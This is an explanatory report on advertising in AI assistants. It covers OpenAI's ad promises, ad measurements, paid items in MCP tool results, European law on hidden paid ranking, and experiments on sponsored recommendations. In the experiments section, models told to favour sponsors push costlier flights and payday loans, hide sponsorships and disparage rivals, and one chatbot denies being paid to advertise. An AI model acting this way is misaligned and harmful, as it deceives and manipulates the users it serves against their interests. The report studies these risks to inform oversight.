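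Users already have trouble telling these relationships apart. In December 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising, a paying subscriber asked about BitLocker, the disk encryption tool in Windows, and got a link to shop at Target. The subscriber took the link for an advertisement, but Gizmodo explained that it technically wasn't one, and that Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT users to its shop.

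OpenAI pays some news organisations to use their articles. Because the publisher is paid rather than paying, a licence is neither paid placement nor paid inclusion, but it could still affect retrieval. If ChatGPT could read the whole of a licensed magazine's tent review but only a short extract from an unlicensed rival's, it would have more text to match and quote from the licensed review. Neither the launch post nor the help page on advertisements mentions licences, so the promise does not settle whether ChatGPT may prefer licensed sources.

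The documents also don't explain how OpenAI chooses the outside search providers that ChatGPT queries. Each provider has its own index and ranking rules. If one of them sold paid inclusion, ChatGPT could retrieve a paid page without OpenAI receiving any money or knowing about the sale. OpenAI's statement about its own advertisers would still be true. A promise about all upstream influence on retrieval would have to cover the providers' contracts and practices, which OpenAI may not be able to inspect.

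Training is the hardest of these to check. OpenAI says "We don't optimize for time spent" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. This commitment is useful because training could shape a model's answers to benefit the advertising business even if the model never receives an advertisement. Evertune, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, ran almost 4,000 prompts a day for four weeks. In *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, it reports that advertisements appeared in 72% of responses to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300", and less often when the prompts asked about a product's qualities.

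An answer that ends by offering to find tents under $200 would therefore probably lead to more advertising than one that ends with advice on pitching the tent. A model trained to increase revenue, or something correlated with it, could learn to make such offers more often. OpenAI's stated principles are a reason to doubt that it trains ChatGPT this way, and there is no public evidence that it does. But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot audit whether training has tilted the answers towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods.

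### Outside measurements

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August 2026. Three of them later wrote a Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), about who sees the advertisements. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the study used 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. The researchers used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

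Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income, or about 18% for each additional $10,000. The researchers could not say why, though advertisers' targeting or differences between the simulated conversations might explain it. They found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

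They also found that the advertisements were clearly separated from the text of the answers, which supports OpenAI's promise about labelling. This provides little evidence about answer independence, because they studied who received advertisements and what the advertisements promoted, not whether the answers would have been different without them.

On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking search and AI results, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the US across 20 subjects. Deda reports that 25.94% of the responses came with an advertisement, always a single one below the answer. The simulated accounts had received about one advertisement for every 35 conversations, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the prompts and the accounts.

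The answer cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of placements and the exact page advertised in only 12 cases. It named the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time.

We would expect such low figures if advertising bought no place in the answers. But they are also compatible with considerable influence, because nobody knows what they would have been without the payments. SE Ranking's 3.63% comes to about 471 placements. If ChatGPT would have cited the same advertisers in 235 of those answers anyway, paying would have doubled their citations, and the overlap would still be only 3.63%.

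The mix of advertisers also keeps the overlap low. Hungryroot, a grocery delivery company, accounted for about 80% of the food and drink advertisements, and few of those answers would have had much reason to cite it. About 14% of all advertisements were no closer in meaning to their prompt than an advertisement picked at random. An advertisement for a clothes retailer appeared with a prompt about the best dating apps for a serious relationship. Companies may also choose to advertise on subjects where ChatGPT does not mention them, which would lower the overlap even if paying slightly raised their chances of appearing in its answers.

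Counting the advertiser's own citations also misses influence that works by leaving sources out. If payment removed the forum thread about leaking Alders from the retrieved sources, the Alder's maker would benefit without being cited or named. A high overlap would not prove that payment influenced the answers either, since a maker of good tents might deserve both the citation and a high relevance score in the auction.

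SE Ranking's earlier study of Google's AI Mode has a better comparison. It covered 50,032 commercial keywords and found the advertiser's domain among the cited sources in 11.53% of cases. It then compared advertisers with similar domains that did not advertise, taking account of backlinks, domain strength and organic visibility. The advertisers had no advantage, according to Search Engine Land. This partly supplies the missing baseline, although similar domains may still differ in how well their products suit a question. The study also concerns Google's system, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's promise.

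Some marketers have looked for signs of advertising's influence in the timing of changes to ChatGPT's citations. Halliday (2026), in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*, reports that citations on brand queries fell 41% after advertising began and recovered by March. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, which uses the marketing agency's client data, dates the start of a change in citations to 1 December, well before the announcement. If Seer is right, the later fall may have been part of a shift already under way. OpenAI could have been preparing for advertising in December or updating its model or search, and neither analysis shows which.

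The SE Ranking data are more relevant to the promise about sensitive topics. ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, and nearly all matched the subject. OpenAI had said in February that advertisements would not appear near health topics. The prompts were commercial, so many may fall outside the narrower category of "personal health" that the help page now uses, but the advertisements would probably still surprise a user who remembered the February wording.

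### How the other assistants compare

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official descriptions in May 2026. The table is based on their survey, except that the AI Mode row describes what SE Ranking observed and the ChatGPT row includes the autumn image test.

| Assistant or feature | Where advertisements appear | Stated or observed design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Below the answer; during image generation in a test | Separate from the answering model |
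| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Existing Google campaigns and auctions |
| Google AI Mode | With the answer, usually two side by side | Advertisers rarely among the cited sources |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains the link to the conversation |
| Perplexity | No paid places among its product cards | An algorithm ranks the products |
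| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements |

Google began showing advertisements in AI Overviews on US desktops in May 2025 and had added 11 more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). An advertisement inside the overview is closer to the generated text than any advertisement in ChatGPT, so the label matters more. Google went further this autumn by testing text advertisements in AI Mode that look like a normal response. Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in its separate Gemini app.

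All of these companies say they either keep paid material separate from the answer or carry none, which is sensible because readers often fail to notice ads woven into an answer. Anthropic's policy of keeping Claude ad-free removes one incentive, but not the risk of planted pages. Perplexity's position is more mixed, since it lets users buy through its product cards but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

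### The argument about incentives

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), the journalist John Battelle thought the first advertisements in ChatGPT looked harmless. He compared them with Google's launch 25 years earlier and expected them to become the prototype for something much more sophisticated. He noted that OpenAI promised independent answers in its launch post but also reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models".

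OpenAI used that freedom in September, when it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by a business. The agent can presumably recommend the sponsor's tents, but a user who has just been talking to ChatGPT may expect the agent to be just as impartial. OpenAI's promise covers ChatGPT's answers, but it isn't obvious that it also covers the agent's.

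Other critics focus on what happens as advertising revenue grows. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the history of social media, where the need for advertising revenue led companies to compete for users' attention and collect data about them. On this view, the promise could be broken gradually, without any single decision that breaks it, if staff make many small changes to answers, shopping features and training, each with a plausible benefit to users, and keep the ones that also raise revenue.

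OpenAI replies that advertising pays for free access to a service that is expensive to run, and that people who dislike ads can choose an ad-free option. It also says advertising is only one source of income, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and fees from developers. This gives OpenAI some reason to keep its answers unbiased, since it would risk its subscription income if people stopped trusting them. But users can punish bias only if they notice it. In March OpenAI reported that advertising had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but those metrics would also stay unchanged if advertising influenced answers in ways users could not see.

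Google's switch to paid listings in its product search gives some support to both sides. The switch reversed what Google had told investors in 2004, but Google announced it and left its ordinary web results unpaid. If OpenAI followed the same course, it would probably change ChatGPT's shopping results before its written answers. It could then charge for shopping listings while still saying, accurately, that advertisements did not influence the rest of what ChatGPT writes.

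## Paid items in the model's input: agent tools and experiments

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answering model cannot, by default, see the advertisements that appear below its answers. Some AI agents, however, call outside services, and the responses, known as tool results, can contain advertisements that the agent's model reads before it writes its answer.

### Advertising on servers for agents

Many agents call these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server describes the tools it offers and the inputs each tool needs. For a shopper who wants a two-person tent, the model might pick a product search tool and fill in "two-person tent" and "$200". If the server returns ten listings, the agent adds them to the model's context, and the model uses them to write its answer. The server's operator could list the Alder first because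 its maker has paid, or attach its own affiliate link to each listing.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on public servers. They collected addresses from software registries, directories of MCP servers, public records of web certificates and other sources, and contacted 332,130 of them in November 2026. Of these, 101,363 listed what they offered without requiring a login.

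The researchers searched the servers' descriptions for signs of advertising. They also called about 355,000 tools that appeared only to read data, using queries written by a language model, and searched the results. An item counted as an advertisement only if there was evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate link. Language models classified the items using written rules.

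The researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57%. Some only mentioned advertising in their descriptions, but 226 returned advertisements. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked only samples of the servers with weak or no signs of advertising. Extrapolating from those samples, they estimate that about 496 servers return advertisements. Advertising was even rarer in MCP programs that people install on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656.

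These figures are shares of servers, so a busy shopping server counts the same as an abandoned experiment, and the census does not measure how often agents encounter advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound because it leaves out the 159,724 addresses that required credentials. They also sent a fixed set of queries from one location on a few dates, and other queries might have returned other advertisements.

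The researchers confirmed 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chatbots, but found references to them in the descriptions of only ten servers. Operators had inserted the advertisements on about half of the 226 servers that returned them. For nearly all the others, the researchers could not tell who had inserted them. Advertisements inserted by operators are the easiest to trace, so some of the unexplained ones may come from networks.

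The census found that most of the advertisements operators inserted were affiliate links. Only 197, on nine servers, were sponsored items, which are more worrying for upstream retrieval influence because they can change which products the model receives and in what order. An operator can add an affiliate link to a tent that its server would have returned anyway, in which case the commission doesn't change what the model reads about the tent. However, an operator that earns commission from only some shops has a reason to favour them.

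Pouryousef and colleagues also tested whether servers choose advertisements to suit the query. They sent repeated and varied queries to 171 tools and measured the overlap between two sets of advertisements as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, for example by adding "buy" and "online", lowered it by 0.40. Targeted advertising could explain these drops, but a product search that puts an affiliate link on every result would show the same pattern, because different queries bring up different products.

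### A label that only the model reads

The researchers checked 6,499 advertisements for five kinds of disclosure, which they took from American and European rules.

| Disclosure in the tool result | Share of advertisements |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Reason for showing this advertisement | 5.5% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
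| Separation from organic results | 6.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

No advertisement had all five. About 65% of the links also hid their destination, mostly because they went through the operator's own website first.

An operator could label every paid tent correctly and the agent's users might still see no labels. On a search page, the user sees the word "Sponsored" next to the advertisement, but in a tool result, the word is only text in the model's context. The model can then recommend the Alder with or without mentioning the payment.

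Ordinary ad blockers would not help much. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the links. Many of the others began on the operator's own site or at a normal shop, so blocking them would also block ordinary content.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard annotation for each paid item in an MCP result, with a sponsored flag, the advertiser's name, the reason the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The client (the application in which the person uses the agent) could then display these fields beside the item regardless of what the model wrote. The researchers want the annotation in the protocol itself because so many operators insert their own advertisements. A standard that only the advertising networks adopted would reach few servers.

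This would work well for an agent that shows its recommendations as product cards, since the client can match each card to an item in the tool result. Prose is harder to label, because a claim may not be about the paid item it came from. If the model writes that tents under $200 tend to leak, and took that claim from a paid item about a more expensive tent, it is not obvious where the client should put the label.

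The annotation also relies on operators to declare their payments, much as Google relies on websites to mark paid links in their code. Clients and directories could check some declarations, because an affiliate code in a link contradicts a claim of no commercial relationship. But a tent maker could pay a flat fee for first place in the list, and nothing in the link would show it. The annotation also wouldn't show the shopper which tent the paid one had displaced.

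### Shopping agents and the "Sponsored" tag

An operator may also lose sales by honestly labelling paid items. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy from a mock online shop they had built. In each trial, an agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one to suit a typical person. The experiment covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random arrangements of each. The researchers shuffled positions, varied prices and ratings, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" at random, so tagged products were on average no better or worse than untagged ones.

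All three models tested were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, but two of them were much more likely to choose products in the top row. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last column is for a product that starts in the bottom row. It is calculated from the study's estimates and ignores the effect of moving another product down.

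| Model | With the "Sponsored" tag | With the tag and a move to the top row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | about 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | about 11% |

Paying for a better position would therefore still be worthwhile for sellers, at least with the first two models. Allouah and colleagues argue more generally that the label makes the seller somewhat less credible, but the payment secures a more prominent place. A tag reading "Overall Pick" had a much larger effect than "Sponsored", raising the 10% to between 20% and 43%. An operator's unexplained endorsement could therefore help a paying seller far more than an advertising label would hurt it.

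The researchers repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, which is close to what an MCP server returns. The models still penalised the "Sponsored" tag and strongly favoured certain positions. Telling them to ignore position did not help much.

These results mean that if the model can read the proposed annotation, an operator that declares its payments will lose some sales to one that does not. The client could remove this penalty by showing the annotation only to the user, but then the model could not give the paid tent less weight or explain the payment when asked.

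The size of the penalty may change. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Pouryousef and colleagues also cite a later study in which the penalty for sponsored items weakened when the agent was told in its instructions that it worked for a booking platform. The agents in the mock shop had no such instructions and were not shopping for a particular customer whose needs they knew.

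### Models told to favour a sponsor

No one seems to have directly measured how often models pass on a label they find in a tool result. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest measuring this by replaying their collected results through real MCP clients. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which the assistant's operator asks it to favour certain companies.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, encouraged the model to favour a few sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. The user asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, a sponsored one and another at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline cannot explain the results. They ran 100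 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The main experiment compares two flights rather than each model's recommendations with and without a sponsor. This is a small weakness, because an assistant without the instruction would have little reason to recommend a similar flight at twice the price.

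On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The difference may reflect an assumption that rich customers mind the extra cost less, but nothing in the task suggested that the more expensive flight was better.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to the question about labels, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. They rarely concealed the price, and the researchers detected no false statements about the flights.

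Models that favoured the sponsor less were not necessarily more likely to disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of recommending the sponsored flight and almost never described it more favourably than the one the user wanted. But when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted sponsors much more heavily but left out the sponsorship only about 37% of the time. The paper calls this omission "concealment", which may suggest more intent than the test can show, since a model that left out the sponsorship unintentionally would also count.

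These rates probably do not apply directly to advertisements in tool results. An operator uses the system prompt to state what it wants, and developers train models to give weight to such instructions. A "[Sponsored]" marker in a list of tents contains no instruction, so a model might be more likely to report it, or might drop it as clutter. Wu and colleagues list tool use among the subjects for later experiments.

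*Just Ask for a Table*, by a research team in Germany, repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%, so the effect was not limited to the original models. The team then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
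| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive. The cheapest-flight rule produced most of the effect without any table. The second request may be more useful to shoppers because it worked almost as well and did not depend on price, which is usually only one consideration in choosing a product such as a tent.

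All four requests also depended on both flights being in the model's input. If a server leaves out the better tent because its maker did not pay, the model cannot put that tent in a table.

The reproduction also shows that some of these rates depend heavily on which model does the judging. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. In the same set of 1,000 replies, including those that never mentioned the sponsored flight, GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% and another model found it in 5%. The low rates after users added their requests hardly changed when a different model judged the replies, so that finding is more reliable than the concealment figures.

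In a more serious case, users in financial distress asked for advice and the system prompt promoted payday lenders. The ten open models mentioned the lenders or their kind of loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted these replies by searching for key phrases, so a few may have been warnings against the loans. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted the lenders, which suggests that developers can train a model to refuse.

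### Whether readers notice

Disclosure in the answer only helps if people see it and understand what it refers to. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*. (They are not the team that traced the Chinese network of paid articles.) They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and could weave a relevant product into its answers. The 179 participants, who believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality, spent about half an hour using it to write stories, plan meals and draft letters.

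One group used the chatbot without ads, a second saw unlabelled ads woven into the answers, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained one. About half of the third group said afterwards that they had not noticed the link, and only three or four people clicked it. The share who missed the link does not measure how many readers overall failed to detect the advertising.

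Many participants noticed products without recognising them as advertisements. Between 67% and 88% of those in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but some assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads. Ratings fell when the ads were labelled.

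About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, instead of clicking on the label. One participant reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. An assistant that can answer such questions truthfully might inform people better than a small link, but it would need accurate information about what was paid for.

Each combination of model and advertising was tested on only about 30 people, and the results apply to one rather discreet label. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even slightly relevant, an average of almost eight times per conversation. Tang, Sun and colleagues expected people to find rarer advertisements less intrusive but harder to spot.

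A label can also change where people want an advertisement to appear. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and inserted the same advertisement before the answer, at two points inside it, or after it. They collected 18,576 human judgements, half on versions with a sponsored label and half on versions without. The label shifted people's preferences towards the end of the answer, roughly where ChatGPT puts its separate ad units. The readers knew they were comparing advertisements, so the study doesn't show what they would have noticed. It also kept the rest of the answer unchanged, whereas a paid item in a real tool result can influence everything the model writes.

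### When the model argues for the sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that this wider influence was large. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it afterwards. In the chat conditions, one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, searched the catalogue with a tool that returned five books at a time. The researchers randomly marked one of the five as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

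Each of the five conditions had about 400 participants. Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the last column gives the average share of each participant's named books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
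| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen in ordinary search, but moving from search to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring about advertisements in tool results, because a server that puts a paid tent first but describes it neutrally would be closer to the second row than the third. However, the server's operator also writes the tent's description and could make it persuasive.

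The labels had surprisingly little effect. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, though the margins of error suggest that a moderate benefit is possible, with a true reduction of up to about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the comparison group, so differences between the participants may have contributed to the result.

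The models' persuasion methods may explain why labels had so little effect. When promoting sponsored books, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about unsponsored books. They also added warnings and reservations about the unsponsored books or gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions. These two treatments of the unsponsored books predicted a participant's choice of a sponsored book more strongly than anything the models said in the sponsored books' favour. Because the models determined when to use them, this correlation does not prove that they caused the choices.

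Readers can't learn about this treatment of rivals from a label on the sponsored book. Suppose an assistant praises the Alder under a "Sponsored" heading and then remarks that the Birch "may not suit everyone". The shopper might discount the praise but accept the remark about the Birch, even though the same payment influenced both. The per-item annotation wouldn't flag the remark either, because the Birch is not a paid item.

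The participants did not seem to regret their choices much. People in the persuasion conditions kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book in those conditions fell by about five percentage points. But the books cost between $3 and $10, and the participants were not spending their own money. Someone buying a $200 tent would have more reason to check the recommendation elsewhere.

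The experiment covered a single shopping session with randomly chosen sponsors. Regular users of a deployed assistant might learn to distrust its recommendations, or come to rely on them more. A real operator could also match sponsors to what it knows about each user, which might make the assistant more persuasive. Experiments like this one show what a model can do when an operator tells it to sell, but not whether any operator has done so. The largest uncertainty is what instructions deployed assistants receive, because operators rarely publish them in full.

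## The law on undisclosed payment for ranking, applied to generated answers

An operator that secretly sold influence over an assistant's answers would probably break consumer law in both the European Union and the United States. But the closest European rule refers to search results and rankings, and the closest American guidance was given in letters to search engines. A court applying either to an AI answer would have to decide whether a generated paragraph counts as a search result, or whether a document that the assistant retrieves but the shopper never sees counts as ranked.

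### The European ban on hidden paid ranking

The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* protects European consumers against misleading and aggressive selling. Its Annex I lists practices that are always unfair. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) added point 11a to that list, and businesses have had to comply since May 2022. Under point 11a, a business that provides search results in response to a consumer's online query must clearly disclose:

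- "any paid advertisement"
- any payment "specifically for achieving higher ranking of products within the search results"

Because the practice is on the list, an authority does not have to show that it misled anyone. *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, guidance from the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, calls missing or unclear disclosure misleading "under all circumstances". The FTC's staff, by contrast, had to base its 2002 argument on what searchers expected and whether payment mattered to them.

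The directive defines ranking as "the relative prominence given to products", whatever technology the business uses. Products include goods, services and digital content. The recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts but do not bind them, mention algorithmic ordering, ratings, visual highlights and "other saliency tools". Ranking therefore does not require a numbered list. An assistant that names the Alder first and labels it "Budget-friendly" seems to give it prominence in this sense.

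Under the recitals, indirect payment also counts, such as a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position. A fee for a general service, such as listing or membership, does not count unless its purpose is a higher ranking. If an assistant's operator charges every shop 3% on sales made through the chat, that is probably a general fee. If shops that agree to pay 6% appear first, the extra 3% is an indirect payment for ranking, and the operator should disclose it.

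The exception for listing fees makes the ban weak against paid inclusion. A flat annual fee like the one Yahoo charged for Site Match would probably qualify for the exception, even if shops that declined to pay never appeared. The FTC staff took a stricter view in their 2013 letters, treating payment for inclusion as a form of advertising.

Payments to third parties, such as a magazine that publishes a flattering review, also fit the ban on undisclosed paid ranking poorly, because the recitals refer to money that a trader pays the provider of the search function. Other items in Annex I cover some of this conduct. One bans editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that a trader paid for it, and another, added in 2019, bans commissioning false consumer reviews.

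### Duties to explain rankings and identify advertisements

Another provision of the UCPD requires disclosure, as do two other EU laws: the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, which protects businesses that depend on online intermediaries, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online services more broadly.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
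| UCPD, Article 7(4a) | Services for finding products from different sellers, except search engines | The main factors in the ranking and their relative importance |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Search engines and intermediaries such as marketplaces | The same, plus how businesses can pay to influence the ranking and what effect this has |
| DSA, Article 26 | Online platforms | That an item is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid, and the main reasons a user is seeing it |
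| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms | The main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them |
| DSA, Article 39 | Very large platforms and search engines | A public archive of their advertisements |

The duties to explain a ranking are fairly light. Under the UCPD, a service can give one general description for all queries and keep its algorithm secret. A shopper could learn from that description that bids affect the ranking, but not that a bid had raised the Alder's position.

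In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. The UCPD exempts search engines from its duty to explain rankings because the regulation already covers them. If the repeal left that exemption in place, search engines would no longer have a specific duty to explain how payment affects their rankings, though point 11a would still apply to them.

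The DSA's advertising rule would cover the ad boxes below ChatGPT's answers, but only if ChatGPT is an online platform. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, which a private chat does not obviously do. ChatGPT's search feature looks more like a search engine. The Commission can designate a search engine as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported a monthly average of about 120 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to September 2025.

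The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and user numbers alone do not trigger them. These duties include independent audits and data access for approved researchers. Regulators can also require the company to explain how its algorithms work, which would be more useful than an advertising archive for finding payments that influence retrieval.

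### A labelled advertisement below the answer

A separate, labelled box below an answer is the easiest case under point 11a. The advertiser has bought a "paid advertisement" and the label discloses it, so the main dispute would be whether it does so "clearly". *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2022) describes a study of paid rankings in which the clarity of disclosures varied significantly with how they were presented. ChatGPT's separate box would probably be easier to defend than the row of products Google tested in AI Mode, where one "Sponsored" heading covered several items.

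Point 11a may not apply when an advertisement appears beside an answer that involved no search query, such as an advertisement for flowers beside a birthday poem the user requested. The operator would still have to make the commercial intent clear under the UCPD's general rules. To establish a breach of those rules, an authority has to show that hiding the intent was likely to affect a consumer's decision.

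### A paid passage in the model's context

In the segment auction, the operator retrieves an advertiser's text and the model turns it into part of the answer. The term "paid advertisement" fits that text well, since the advertiser has paid for promotional material. The advertiser is probably also paying for "higher ranking", because the payment buys a prominent place in the answer.

The operator's best argument would be that the answer is not "search results". On a narrow reading, the results are the documents the retriever found, and the answer is new text about them. Annex I is an exhaustive list, so a court cannot extend it to a practice that merely resembles one of its items.

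The broader reading seems better. The definition of ranking covers prominence "communicated" by any technological means, and the related duty to explain rankings applies to a query in the form of "a keyword, phrase or other input". A shopper who asks for a tent and gets three recommendations has, in the ordinary sense, searched for products and received results. The argument is weaker when the assistant answers from its training without searching. An authority might then have to rely on the general rules.

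A "Sponsored" marker that only the model reads would not satisfy point 11a, because the operator has to inform the consumer. Responsibility is less clear when an outside tool supplies the paid passage. Suppose an MCP server's operator takes money to list the Alder first. The assistant's operator gives the shopper the answer but receives none of that money and may not know about the payment. Point 11a does not specify who must receive the money, so it could still cover the assistant's operator. The recital about payments to the search provider suggests that the server's operator is responsible instead, but that operator may never deal with the shopper directly.

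### A bid that slightly reweights ordinary documents

Now suppose the Alder's maker pays the assistant's operator to raise the score of a magazine's favourable review. The payment is plainly meant to achieve a higher ranking of something. Point 11a sets no minimum effect, so a slight increase in the score still counts. The operator also could not defend itself by showing that the review would have reached the model anyway, because the wording depends on the purpose of the payment. But lawyers could dispute other parts of the rule:

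- **"Of products".** The payment raises a review, not a tent. An authority could reply that the review is itself a product, since products include digital content. It could also argue that the payment makes the Alder more prominent in the answer, which seems stronger because this is what the tent maker wants to buy.
- **"Within the search results".** The retriever's ranking is internal, and the shopper sees only the finished answer. The definition covers prominence as "presented, organised or communicated" by the business. "Organised" could include an internal order, but the other two verbs suggest something that reaches the consumer.
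- **"Clearly disclosing".** The recitals expect the operator to tell consumers that a trader has paid for a product's higher ranking. A general notice that payments affect the choice of sources may be too vague for this, and a label on the review could mislead readers about the magazine.

The DSA's advertising rule is a worse fit, even for an operator that runs an online platform, because it defines an advertisement as information designed to promote somebody's message. An independent review is not written for that purpose.

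Point 11a would be even harder to apply to a payment to push down the forum thread about leaking Alders, because its literal wording covers payment for a higher ranking of products, and this payment buys a lower ranking for a document. An authority could reasonably argue that prominence is relative, so lowering the thread raises the Alder. But a court would then have to treat a payment to demote one item as a payment to promote another.

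### Enforcement and reform in Europe

National authorities enforce the UCPD. When they act together against an infringement that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries, or at least €2 million if its turnover is unknown. Consumers also have a right to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. No authority seems to have applied point 11a to an AI-written answer yet.

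An Australian case suggests how a court might treat payment as one ranking factor among several. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it helped people find cheap rooms, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid per click. Australia's Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and in 2022 it ordered a penalty of A$44.7 million. Trivago was ranking real hotel rates, not inserting advertisements, so its conduct was fairly close to reweighting ordinary documents. However, the case depended heavily on Trivago's own advertising, so a similar law might be harder to apply to an assistant that never claimed to find the best product.

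The Commission scheduled its Digital Fairness Act proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act is meant to update consumer law for practices such as manipulative design and influencer marketing. A proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states approve it, so for now disputes about AI answers will depend on the wording of existing law.

### The American position and the FTC's draft of July 2026

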